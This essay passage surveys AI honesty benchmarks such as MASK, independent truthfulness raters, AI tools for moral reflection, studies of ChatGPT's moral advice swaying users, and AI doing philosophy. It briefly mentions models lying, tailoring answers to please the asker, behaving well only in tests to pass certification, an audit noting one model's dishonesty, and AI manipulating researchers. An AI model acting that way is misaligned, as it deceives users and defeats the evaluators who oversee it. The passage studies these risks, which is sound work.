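MASK is less exposed to this problem because its graders, GPT-4o and o3-mini, only have to identify what a model claimed, and a program then compares the claims. But when Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs only 86.4% of the time. If a model scores 96, the graders labelled only 4% of its answers as lies, so they can't have mistaken many honest answers for lies. But we can't tell from the score how many lies they missed, and if they missed half, the model lied in 8% of cases.

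Using graders from several companies and having people recheck a random sample would catch many of these errors. These checks will not be enough if models come to understand a subject better than any available grader. Evans and colleagues compare this to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They suggest giving human graders help from AI systems already found to be trustworthy, and developing tools that reveal a model's beliefs directly. The first approach works only if those systems don't share the model's errors, and the second depends on research that may not succeed.

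### Questions without an agreed answer

Most benchmarks include only questions with known answers. MASK also excludes subjective or widely debated questions. It excludes prompts that present new evidence too, because the evidence might give a model a good reason to change its answer. These rules are sensible, but they exclude most questions about novel risks.

Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfidence on disputed questions rather than any particular view. A model could suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. It would fail if it put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1% or at 6% without qualification, but pass if it gave both medians from the 2022 tournament and added that nobody knows which is closer to the truth. However, developers could satisfy this rule by adding caveats to everything, and users would soon learn to ignore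 them.

Testers can learn more by checking honesty, because they don't need to know the right answer. They could ask a model for the risk of extinction while posing as a worried campaigner, then as an executive at an AI company, and then without a role. If the model tells the campaigner 6% and the executive 1%, it is adjusting at least one answer to please the person asking. This test would not catch a model that gives everyone the same badly mistaken number.

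### Who could run independent ratings

Most of the newest scores above come from the companies that made the models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, from Concordia AI, points out that such self-assessments are not standardised or independently verified.

Some outside organisations already publish ratings that cover honesty. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes an index that averages six tests, including MASK and a test of overconfidence on difficult academic questions. The average also covers risks such as help with dangerous virology, so a model can rank well overall even if it is dishonest. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, although Anthropic's audit had noted a tendency towards dishonesty.

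Where scoring requires judgement, a panel could grade models on truthfulness, much as the independent review panel in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety. For political questions, the panel could borrow the rule behind Community Notes and count an answer as fair only if people who usually disagree with each other accept it.

Evans and colleagues describe two jobs for such institutions. A certifier would test a system before release, and an adjudicator would investigate complaints about what it tells people after release. Companies could set up these bodies voluntarily, or governments could require them. Both jobs matter because a model could pass certification by behaving well only in tests, and adjudication would come too late for anyone who had already acted on a false answer.

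The greatest danger is that a government or company gains control of an official rater and uses it for propaganda or censorship. Even a well-meaning rater could make a mistake permanent by penalising every system that contradicts it. Evans and colleagues recommend publishing the reasons for judgements and treating many judgements as provisional. Having several raters with different funders would also help. If one rater marked down a developer for warning about a real danger, the developer could point to the others.

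## Using AI to examine one's own moral views

Someone with a perfectly truthful AI system could learn how farms keep pigs and how much pigs seem to feel, and still draw the wrong conclusion about whether to eat them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want AI to help people reflect on their moral views as well as the facts. The case for this rests largely on history, because whole societies have done terrible things without noticing they were wrong.

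### Wrongs that a society does not notice

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that we are probably committing a moral catastrophe now. He uses the term for wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), large in scale (roughly a million victims a year), and the shared responsibility of many members of society.

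Williams first argues from history that nearly every society has had horrific moral blind spots, and that many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Like them, we can see how far our values have improved but not how far they still have to go. A critic could reply that the same history shows progress, so the remaining errors may be small. Williams thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when racial segregation was normal. So we are probably still wrong about something, though it doesn't follow that the error is catastrophic.

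His second argument is based on the number of ways a society can go wrong, not on history. A society can be wrong about who matters, what harms them, how to punish criminals, or what it owes to the poor and to future generations. Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of 15 such questions, that our practices are not catastrophic. If the errors are independent, the chance that we are right about all 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so more likely than not, at least one of our practices is catastrophic.

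This result depends heavily on how the errors are related. If no two of them could occur together, the chance of at least one would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. If they always occurred together, it would be 5%. Williams mentions errors that exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But other errors probably go together, because a society with a mistaken idea of who matters could be wrong about several groups at once. The 5% is also only an illustration, but even at 1% per question, with independent errors, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14%, which is still high for something so bad.

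Both arguments assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. A relativist would answer that a society following its own values cannot be morally mistaken. Other philosophers accept that moral truths exist but think innocent mistakes are always excused. Williams replies that some Nazis were probably sincere, and that their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved but did not stop their lives from being moral disasters. This won't persuade a committed relativist. The objection about excuses matters less because it concerns blame, and victims have the same reason to want a mistake found whether or not it is excused.

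We can't avoid every practice that might be wrong. Fighting too many foreign wars could be catastrophic, but so could failing to rescue people from tyrants. Williams recommends that society instead make faster intellectual progress, to find its mistakes sooner, and stay flexible enough to correct them. He would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war for this, though he admits that they might also turn out to be wrong.

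A moral catastrophe becomes existential if it is vast and nobody can ever correct it. In 1861, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented any later amendment from restoring that power. The states never ratified it. A more durable rule, perhaps enforced by machines, could preserve a moral error for as long as civilisation lasted. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that AI tools for making binding commitments could let humanity "lock in" choices before it is wise enough to make them. People in such a future might be safe and rich, but if their prosperity depended on mistreating billions of other minds, humanity would have lost most of what made its prospects good.

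### Testing a moral view, step by step

Philosophers often examine moral views by seeking reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches by revising their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. An AI system could guide someone through this process in conversation.

A man who owns a dog and eats pork might begin by stating that he is sure it would be wrong to keep his dog for most of its life in a crate too small to turn around in.

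The AI then asks him why, and suggests principles that would explain his answer. One is that it is wrong to make an animal suffer badly for a small human benefit, and another is that it is wrong to betray an animal that trusts you. Both fit his judgement, so he needs more cases to choose between them. The AI asks about a stray dog that has never met a person. He thinks crating it would be just as wrong, so betrayal can't be the whole explanation. The AI next asks about a sow in the same kind of crate, and he minds much less, although his remaining principle applies equally to her.

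Someone examining their own moral views needs facts. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on what he would want to know before deciding whether to eat meat: how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and how giving up meat would affect human health and the food supply. An AI system can gather this evidence quickly, but a mistake at this stage could undermine all the reasoning that follows.

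The AI should then make the best case against whichever view he leans towards. If he wants to give up pork, it could point out that most farm pigs would never have lived if nobody ate them, and that about half a million Americans work in meat processing. If he wants to keep eating it, the AI could use an argument from Williams. Suppose a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. The United States kills about a hundred million pigs a year, which would then be as bad as killing a million people.

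Finally, he revises his views. He notices that the argument about pigs that would never have lived defends farming only if their lives are worth living, so it doesn't justify the crates. He also tests Williams's multiplication, which implies that he should save 200 pigs rather than one person. He can't accept that, so he rejects the multiplication, keeps his principle about suffering, and stops buying pork from farms that use crates.

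He could also have made his views consistent by deciding that his concern for dogs was sentimental and that no animal matters. Consistency alone does not favour either revision. A slave owner's principles and judgements could also have been perfectly consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu distinguish narrow reflective equilibrium, which stays within one moral outlook, from wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also weigh rival outlooks against their own. The wide version is more likely to expose a shared error, provided somebody has thought of an outlook that reveals it.

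### Advisers, questioners, judges and mediators

Designers disagree about how much of this work the machine should do. Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral adviser would apply values that the user supplies. For example, it might find a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food or meat from non-intensive farms, and rank the alternatives by how well they meet the user's standards. If users can't state their values, it would ask them about various situations and work out a set of rules from their answers. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values often change and that people don't always recognise their own, so an adviser that treats values as a fixed list may apply the wrong ones.

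Giubilini and Savulescu argue that unwelcome advice from an AI can prompt users to reflect on their values. This is their answer to the objection that an adviser that takes the user's values as given seems poorly suited to revealing that those values are mistaken. For example, a user who asks for the most altruistic choice may be told to give away half their income, and then either give a third or decide that they don't want to be that altruistic after all.

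A panel of moral experts would build in basic "moral filters", for instance against killing or stealing, to stop the adviser from helping psychopaths. This is sensible, but Williams's argument from history applies to the panel too. Respected experts in South Carolina in 1850 might have added a filter against helping slaves escape.

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant modelled on Socrates. It would ask what a word means, what evidence supports a claim, and whether two judgements contradict each other, and leave the answers to the user. This design is the closest to the conversation about pigs. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to have no values of its own, but that seems impossible, because it has to choose which inconsistencies are worth asking about. For example, an assistant that never mentioned pigs would have left the man's views unchanged.

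Delphi, a model from 2021, simply gave moral verdicts. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, taken from existing datasets labelled by crowdworkers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that these judgements mix morality with other things. Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and said a Mormon "shouldn't" drink coffee, which reflects a religious rule. The critique also questions how anyone could tell whether the situations were a representative sample. A more basic problem for finding unknown wrongs is that a model that learns to predict common opinion will repeat its mistakes, just as a model trained on Roman opinion would have approved of slavery.

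The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, works with groups and is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people can reach agreement through discussion. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains, one model drafts statements from the participants' written opinions and a second predicts how far they would endorse each one. The participants criticise the result and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the experiment in April and May 2023. Just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, which incorporated dissenting views as well as the majority's.

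Agreement is useful to people who have to live together, but it is weak evidence that they are right. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the "common ground" that the machine is meant to find as what people accept for the sake of the conversation, even if they don't believe it. The machine also doesn't inform participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so it can't correct a factual mistake they all make. Pigs and future people can't submit opinions, so farmers and shoppers could agree on a statement about pork that leaves out the pigs, who have the most at stake.

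### What happens when people take AI's moral advice

The best-known experiment took place in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had first asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some answers were for the sacrifice and others were against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each participant, together with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

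The advice shifted people's judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, it even determined whether most of them approved of the push. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Yet 80% of participants thought they would have made the same judgement without any advice.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so less attentive users may react differently. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so we can compare the effects of opposite answers but can't tell how far either one moved people from their original views. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two later studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's,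 although some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, were harder to shift.

Models also have biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, the first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when the choice was between breaking a moral rule and accepting a worse outcome, the models had a stronger omission bias than people, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

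A second study, with 474 people, found that most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The difference between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I stop eating pork?" and "Should I carry on eating pork?" Both biases reappeared in a third study, on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They probably came from fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, because models without it behaved differently.

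The omission bias is particularly worrying here because, if society is doing something terrible, a tool biased towards leaving things alone will tend to help that continue. The dilemmas did not test this directly, since declining to act in an emergency is different from defending an existing practice.

Other tests suggest caution about any single measurement of a model's morals. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas in which the people involved differed in protected attributes (characteristics such as race or sex). Every model showed significant biases, which varied by type of model and by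 dilemma. *A moral Turing test*, published in August 2026, reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced a human framing effect, in which people approve of a sacrifice more readily when it feels impersonal. Those models are about four years old, and most of the biases above also come from models that developers have since replaced. Researchers should repeat the tests before assuming that current systems share these biases.

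People often like AI models' moral advice. Scientific American cites two studies that support its quality and quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who calls models' moral reasoning "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". But Maier told PsyPost that models are good at giving answers that only "superficially appear compelling". High ratings don't show who is right, because raters judge advice by the moral views they already have. For example, raters in a slave society might have given their highest marks to a thoughtful essay on treating slaves kindly.

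### Changed views and better views

These experiments show that people's moral opinions changed, but they can't show whether AI made those opinions better or worse. Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' judgement, but they had no independent way to tell which judgements were right. Their results do support the narrower criticism that opposite advice led similar people to opposite conclusions about the same bridge dilemma. If the dilemma has a right answer, those conclusions can't both be correct.

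No event will show whether eating pigs was wrong, but researchers could look for signs that people's views after talking with an AI depend on the reasons it gave and not on accidents such as their order. For example, the AI could present the case for eating meat first to a randomly chosen half of the participants and the case against first to the rest. If the two groups ended with different views, the order of the arguments would have affected those views. If they ended with the same views, that would be a good sign, though the AI could also have pushed everyone in the same wrong direction.

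### Lost skill, lost variety and the makers' values

People who let a machine do their moral thinking may get worse at it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm on a related point about intelligence, that it is easier to act as if one were cleverer by using AI than to become cleverer. Defenders of these tools can reply that the risk depends on what people hand over. A shopper who cares about hens loses little by letting an app find the right eggs. Someone who lets the app decide whether hens matter gives up much more, and an AI questioner would leave that decision to them. To test whether using such a questioner improves people's moral reasoning, researchers could take it away after several months and give them new cases. Krügel and colleagues' experiment, which took each person about five minutes, was too short to test this.

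Moral views may also become less varied if millions of people discuss their doubts with the same few models. Those models learned mostly from Western text, and PsyPost describes research into whether they stereotype the moral values of other cultures. A mediator that searches for agreement could narrow the range of opinion further. Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, objects that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. A narrower range of opinion could make unknown wrongs harder to find, because the people who first notice one usually disagree with almost everybody else.

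Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose several AI conversation partners with different outlooks rather than a single oracle that knows the right answers. A user might discuss pork with a utilitarian, a Buddhist and a cattle farmer. This would probably help, but if one company trained all three, they could share the same blind spots. Many people are also reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A group that used an AI mediator might therefore lose some of its dissenters before the discussion began.

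The tools also carry their makers' values, which can enter unintentionally. According to 404 Media, Cheung's team thinks the bias towards "no" may have come from attempts to make chatbots behave well. The choice of what an AI mediator optimises and how it combines people's opinions reflects a view of what discussion is for.

Parents, priests and teachers also pass on their values, and few people think children should grow up without that influence. The comparison is fair for one conversation but much less fair for a system that advises a large part of the population, because no priest has ever reached that many people. Users can partly protect themselves by asking the same question in opposite forms and by consulting models from different companies. These checks would reveal the bias towards "no" and any values on which the companies differ, but not an error that all the companies share with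 their users, which is the kind that worries Williams.

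## Having AI work on philosophical questions

An AI questioner leaves people to decide for themselves on moral questions, such as whether pigs matter. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also hope that AI systems could work on hard philosophical questions directly. People have disagreed about most of these questions for centuries without much harm, but a few are more urgent because powerful AI systems will have to act on some answer, whether or not anybody has found the right one.

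### Questions that AI systems cannot avoid

One of these questions comes from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) opens with a standard puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box.

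If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both boxes get $101,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is good evidence that the million is in it. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone.

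AI systems could face a similar choice whenever they deal with copies of themselves. Suppose two copies of one model advise rival countries on whether to keep a ceasefire. Each country does better by breaking it, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. A model that reasons causally will advise both countries to break the ceasefire. One that reasons evidentially will expect its copy to give the same advice, so it will recommend keeping the ceasefire. But if it mistakes a different system for a copy, its country may keep a ceasefire that the other side breaks. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), thinks that AI systems with the wrong approach to decision theory could plausibly cause a catastrophe in a conflict or negotiation. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the paper.

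Another question is whether digital minds have moral status, meaning that their welfare matters for its own sake. If ten billion copies of an AI system can suffer and everyone treats them as tools, the victims could outnumber humans. But if the copies feel nothing, giving each one a vote would let software with no welfare of its own outvote eight billion people.

Nobody knows which view is true, so there is also the question of how to act under moral uncertainty. An AI system that is 90% sure the copies can't suffer could act on the more likely view and ignore them. Or it could weight each view by its probability and treat the risk as equivalent to a billion victims. The second rule seems more careful, but it gives enormous influence to extreme theories. If a theory had a one-in-a-million chance of being right and put a quadrillion beings at stake, the rule would also count that risk as a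 billion victims.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but whether emotional rhetoric is manipulative is much harder to decide. An AI system that can predict how people will react to anything it tells them will face this problem constantly. Asking them often won't solve it, because the system may know that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no.

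If a widely used AI system has a mistaken view of manipulation, every copy could make the same mistake and together they could mislead far more people than one person could. Carlsmith thinks such errors are existential only if they put humanity on a permanently worse path, for instance through early decisions about global government or settling space. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, is more worried. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he predicts that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste most of the future's potential. He wants researchers to study what philosophy is and how it makes progress (metaphilosophy) before relying on AI to do philosophy.

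### Whether any of this is urgent

Dai has found few people willing to work on the problem with him. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes four people he knows who have thought about it. One expects the first well-behaved superintelligence to create digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophy to them. Another is confident they have a solution but has been too busy to publish it. A third keeps the problem in the back of their mind, and the fourth considers it important but is better at other work.

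One reader of Dai's post thought that humanity could die out before metaphilosophy mattered, and that people should first gain time through regulation and safety work. The reader also doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, and argued that people learn more by testing ideas in the real world, such as by building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions such tests would answer. Another reader thought that if there is no right answer, people have more reason to decide which methods they endorse before handing the work to machines.

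Carlsmith agrees with part of the case for waiting. An AI system needs no subtle philosophy to recognise that it should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. When a well-behaved system is unsure about a philosophical point, it can often ask. Unclear cases may also matter less. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program counts as alive, because the features that make this doubtful also make the pattern less like the life they care about. He would therefore first build AI systems that are safe and useful without much philosophical skill, and then use them to help with the harder questions.

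He makes an exception for manipulation, because those first systems could already manipulate the researchers who work with them. This exception seems right, since humanity has to address manipulation before it takes the AI's advice, whereas it can leave the moral status of digital minds undecided for a while if it keeps its options open.

### Nobody has the answer key

Philosophy has no agreed test for whether an answer is right, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line and events eventually settle a forecast. Ethics also lacks the partial substitute that Carlsmith points out for forecasts about the distant future, where evaluators can score similar forecasts about next year.

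Dai describes philosophy as a debate with no fixed length. A proof ends a mathematical dispute, perhaps after another round or two to find and fix mistakes, but people can always raise a new objection to a philosophical argument, and then a new reply to the objection. He compares the process to a computer that can keep changing its answer. Even if it eventually settles on the right one, observers can't tell whether it has done so yet.

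By contrast, the philosopher Timothy Williamson considers philosophy a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) explains that, in his view, it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If he is right, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too. The post still considers Dai more likely to be right. A reply to it gives a good reason to agree, which is that mathematics has formal logic and science has at least a rough mathematical model of learning from evidence, but philosophy has nothing comparable.

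The answers to some philosophical questions may also depend on human attitudes. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy". He expects a superintelligent system to know how people would extend an idea such as honesty to a new case, but he worries more about whether it would be disposed to reason that way itself. A test could show that a system has this knowledge without showing how the system will use it.

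### Substitutes for an answer key

The most obvious substitute is to ask experts to rate arguments. In 2024 the research organisation AI Impacts and Owen Cotton-Barratt ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. One reason Cotton-Barratt gave was that people make better choices when they can draw on deep and wise thinking. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the competition attracted 90 entries, and that the four judges agreed more about which essays belonged in the top four than about their order.

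They also disagreed about whether arguments were sound. A runner-up essay by Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel claimed that philosophy requires "cross-context deduction", which is especially hard for language models. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, thought the essay had identified a distinct enough ability. Another, the philosopher David Manley, objected that the essay used "context" to mean a field of inquiry for people but user-supplied text for models. If he is right, models' difficulty with one kind of context is no evidence about the other. Qualified readers can therefore disagree about whether an ambiguity ruins an argument, and they can all miss an error that their profession shares.

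Experts may also become unable to judge the best AI systems. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade the first systems, those systems grade better ones, and so on. This relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Graders would judge the reasoning, whether or not they liked the conclusion. But a small bias in the first graders could persist through every later round of grading. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers who never agree.

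A tester can insert a known mistake into an argument and check whether the model finds it, which gives graders a definite answer. Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 in the competition for proposing more datasets of this general kind, covering skills such as detecting errors and misleading statements. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest collecting examples of identified errors. The method can't test for mistakes that nobody has recognised. It also covers only part of philosophical reasoning, which Dai divides into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in the light of past arguments. A model could be excellent at criticising ideas and still never think of the one that resolves a problem.

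In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides which made the better case. Each can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't need to find them alone. But neither will attack an assumption they share, and the judge may reward skill at arguing rather than a correct answer. If Dai is right that philosophical disputes have no fixed length, the last speaker could also win because time ran out before the other could reply.

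Testers can check whether a model is consistent, though not whether it is right, by asking the same question in different words. A model is unreliable if it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the prizes are in dollars but both when they are in euros. Testers can easily mistake a different problem for a restatement, however, and wrongly mark a model as inconsistent. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if it expected you to take one box on seeing it. Someone who follows evidential decision theory takes one box in the original problem but both in this variant, because they can already see the money.

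Bentham's Bulldog credits Carl Shulman with a plan to train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. Researchers would test which systems do best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those systems the philosophical questions. If very different systems gave the same answer, that would be some evidence for it.

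A method that works in physics could still fail in ethics, where the right conclusion may depend on starting with the right intuitions. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), every current language model has absorbed something close to the world's entire philosophical literature, so systems that seem different may agree because they learned from the same texts. When a reader suggested improving models until they consistently agreed, Dai replied that all of them might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

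### Grading a critique of a bad argument

Planted errors are the easiest of these methods to try today. Suppose a tester gives a model this argument:

1. People can wrong anything that has interests.
2. A chess program has an interest in protecting its king.
3. So people can wrong a chess program.

The argument equivocates by using "having interests" in two senses. In the first line, the phrase means having a welfare, so that events can be good or bad for the thing itself, but in the second it means only that the program pursues a goal.

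Suppose the model replies that the argument fails because "interest" means welfare in the first line and a goal in the second, and concludes that nobody can wrong a chess program. A reviewer might mark this reply as follows.

| What the reviewer looks for | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the ambiguous word | 2 | 2 |
| Gives both meanings | 2 | 2 |
| Shows that the argument fails if the word keeps either meaning throughout | 4 | 0 |
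| Leaves open whether the conclusion is true | 2 | 0 |

The reply gets 4 points out of 10 for finding the planted error. To earn another four, it would have to test both meanings of "interest" in each premise. If "interest" means welfare, the first premise is plausible, but the program's moves are no evidence for the second. If it means a goal, the second premise is true, but the first would imply that people can wrong a thermostat. The reply lost the last two points for treating the conclusion as false because the argument was bad, since a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. That mistake would matter a great deal if a developer used the reply to decide that no program could ever have moral status.

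Tests of the reviewer also need sound arguments as controls. If the second line were about a dog's interest in avoiding pain, the word would keep its meaning and the argument would be valid. If a model reports an equivocation in 90% of flawed arguments and 60% of sound ones, and half of the arguments are flawed, 40% of its reports are false. Testers should also write new examples, since a model may have memorized the standard ones from logic textbooks.

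This scheme works because the tester knows what is wrong with the argument. With a real argument about digital minds, two reviewers could disagree about whether the word "interest" changes meaning, as Nguyen and Manley disagreed about the runner-up essay.

### What experiments have measured

The best-known experiment on AI and philosophy tested whether a model could imitate a philosopher. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 extra training on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting for quality. They then asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

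The 25 experts on Dennett's work scored higher than the 20% that guessing would give, but lower than the researchers expected. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants could barely tell the model from a human philosopher.

These results show that even an early model could write like a particular philosopher. Nobody graded its arguments, so we can't conclude that they were good, and a model could imitate Dennett's mistakes as well as his insights. GPT-3 is long out of date, yet *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, cites this kind of result as evidence of how well the models replicate philosophical reasoning.

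Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take* describes how David Freeborn later gave several newer models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asks professional philosophers where they stand on major questions. This is a good way to find out which views a model tends to express and whether companies' models differ. But it doesn't show which model is better at philosophy, because the majority view among philosophers can be wrong.

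In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, a subject where testers can grade some answers. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, but they agree that causal decision theory recommends taking two. A tester can therefore grade whether a model understands each decision theory, and separately record which one it would follow. Only the first result should count toward the model's score, but the second would be useful to anyone planning to let copies of the model negotiate with each other.

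Evidence on the overall quality of AI's philosophical work consists mostly of impressions. In Bentham's Bulldog's judgement, current models are better than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students, and there is a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. After reading the competition essays, the judge Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, wrote that the area "really needs a lot of work".

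### Persuasive errors that outpace the reviewers

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to make fast progress in philosophy because philosophers rarely need to wait for experiments. But AI could also produce bad arguments faster than anyone can assess them. If reviewers accept only 1% of bad arguments and a model writes 1,000 of them for the same false conclusion, about ten will get through. The chance that reviewers catch every one is about 1 in 23,000, assuming their mistakes are independent. Anyone who reads only the accepted arguments will then find about ten apparently good reasons to believe something false.

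More AI reviewers would help with the volume of arguments, as in the ladder, but the arguments that survived would be those that exploit weaknesses the reviewers share. A better safeguard is to search for objections as hard as for arguments, and to publish each argument with the strongest objections to it. Readers would at least know how many attempts it took to find ten good arguments, and what objections the same effort found. This works only if false conclusions are easier to attack than to defend, which is plausible when the argument relies on an equivocation, but much less certain when it relies on a false moral premise that most people find obvious.

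Manley would want to inspect an AI system's whole chain of reasoning before trusting its philosophical hunches. Oscar Delaney, another runner-up in AI Impacts' competition, similarly prefers careful systems whose reasons people can check over "wise" ones that dispense insights. Their rule would protect people from conclusions that nobody can explain. But some of Carlsmith's cases are too complicated for people to follow, so people would have to either trust the system or do without its answer. Doing without is usually acceptable if the decision can wait.

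AI can also help philosophers without reaching any conclusions of its own. In his competition essay, Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a map of the philosophical literature that would show where the main disagreements lie and which objections nobody has answered. Maximilian Noichl built a small prototype for work on the philosophy of AI. Such a map could leave out an objection or wrongly mark one as answered, but these are factual mistakes that the philosopher who raised the objection could point out.

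## Getting decision-makers to use the results without being misled

Colombian officials had an accurate map of the danger from Nevado del Ruiz but ordered no evacuation, so better forecasting alone would not have saved Armero. An office that learns to trust AI forecasts could make the opposite mistake and act on one that is badly wrong. Governments have tried to use crowd forecasts since the early 2000s, and their experience suggests how they might use AI forecasts.

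### The US intelligence agencies' market

In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency planned a market for bets on political events. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that controversy about betting on national security quickly ended the programme.

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened on a classified network in 2010 and used points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it. One official they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market, about one or two a year. The National Intelligence Council, which works across the agencies, took charge of the market for a while and then returned it to IARPA, the agencies' research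 arm. IARPA decided that running a finished system was not its job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

The prediction market may have deserved more attention. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found that its probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcome than those in intelligence reports. For an event that happened, that is like giving 71% instead of 60%. But the reports mostly gave likelihoods in words, so five outside analysts had to estimate the probability each one implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes that the comparison shows the market was more accurate.

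Estimating a probability from words is hard even with official definitions. American intelligence standards define "likely" as 55% to 80%. When Ciocca and colleagues asked policy experts and former analysts what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%. Most of the experts preferred percentages.

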